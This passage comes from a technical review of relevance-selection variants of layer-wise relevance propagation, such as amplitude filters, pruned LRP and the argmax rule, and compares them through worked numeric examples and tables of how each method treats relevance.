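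Their pass filter sets values to zero if they exceed a chosen fraction of the layer's maximum, and their clamp filter lowers those values to that threshold instead. If the relevance values are 10, 2, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 0.2, the pass filter gives 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the clamp filter gives 2, 2, 1 and 1. The total falls from 14 to 4 with the pass filter and to 6 with the clamp filter, so neither conserves relevance.

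Tjoa and colleagues measured how much of the scan's bright area the heatmap covered. For their smallest images, the pass filter at 0.2 raised coverage from 0.0079 to 0.2587. When they instead removed the low values, coverage fell almost to zero, even if the cutoff was only 5% of the maximum. They conclude that the low values carry much of the information.

Coverage is a poor test of an explanation, however, because a heatmap that marked the whole scan would score 1. The filters make heatmaps broader, which raises the score whether or not the network used the added regions. Tjoa and colleagues treat coverage only as a first indicator and say that judging the heatmaps properly would require medical knowledge.

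Tjoa and Guan's (2020) explanation for the high values did not hold in other networks. In *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network*, they reasoned that if the high values were errors, these values should become less prominent as a network learns. They trained four networks on handwritten digits and tracked the ratio between high and low relevance values. The ratio fell in one network but rose in the other three, most clearly in the two small ones.

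Tjoa and Guan therefore doubled the highest values in some layers of the small networks instead of removing them. The heatmaps then seemed to have less noise outside the digits, but Tjoa and Guan say they are not claiming a measurable improvement. So even when two networks show the same pattern of relevance, the highest values might need to be removed in one and amplified in the other, and the user can't tell which is right from the heatmap alone.

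*Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bhati, Neha and colleagues, 2024) selects neurons in VGG-16 by comparing each neuron's score with the mean minus one standard deviation. According to the text, the method keeps neurons above this threshold, but the published algorithm sets those neurons to zero, so the direction of the threshold is unclear. The paper illustrates the method mainly with a picture of a castle and does not compare it with other forms of LRP.

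### What each method can hide

The methods differ most when a decision has many small causes. Suppose that a neuron with a relevance of 10 has one input that contributes 4 and ten that contribute about 0.6 each, and that the layer contains no other neurons:

| Method | Large input | Ten small inputs together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+-rule | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Argmax rule | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| PLRP-λ, p = 15% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
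| Pass filter at 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Clamp filter at 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |

The argmax rule conserves all relevance, but it assigns all of it to the large input, which supplied only 40% of the result. Pruned LRP removes only two of the small inputs here, though the effect can add up over many layers. The pass filter assigns no relevance to the largest contributor.

Evidence against the class raises a separate problem:

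| Method | Selects by | Conserves relevance? | Evidence against the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLRP | Positive gradient | Only if it rescales | Lost |
| Argmax rule | Largest contribution to each neuron | Yes | Lost |
| Pruned LRP | Size of relevance in each layer | Yes | Kept if strong |
| RectGrad | Activation times gradient | No, it passes gradients | Lost |
| Amplitude filters | Removes or limits the largest relevance | No | Kept if weak |

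Pruned LRP is the only one of these methods designed to keep both the total relevance and strong evidence against the class. It can keep that evidence only if the underlying propagation rule produces negative relevance, which the z+-rule does not.

Two methods from 2026 avoid permanently discarding neurons. Gibaru and Nyiri modify the alpha-beta rule so that each neuron has its own balance between positive and negative contributions. In one version, strongly active neurons send more of their relevance to the inputs that excite them, and weakly active neurons send more to the inputs that inhibit them. If a neuron has contributions of only one sign, the rule adjusts to conserve relevance.

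Xiong and colleagues let the user choose a set of neurons, in one or more layers, and the backward pass adds up only the relevance that flows through them. In the worked example with the z+-rule, choosing input 1 gives 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 flows through input 3. The argmax rule would assign input 1 a relevance of 1. With this approach, the user can see how much relevance a selective explanation leaves out, but has to decide which neurons to examine.
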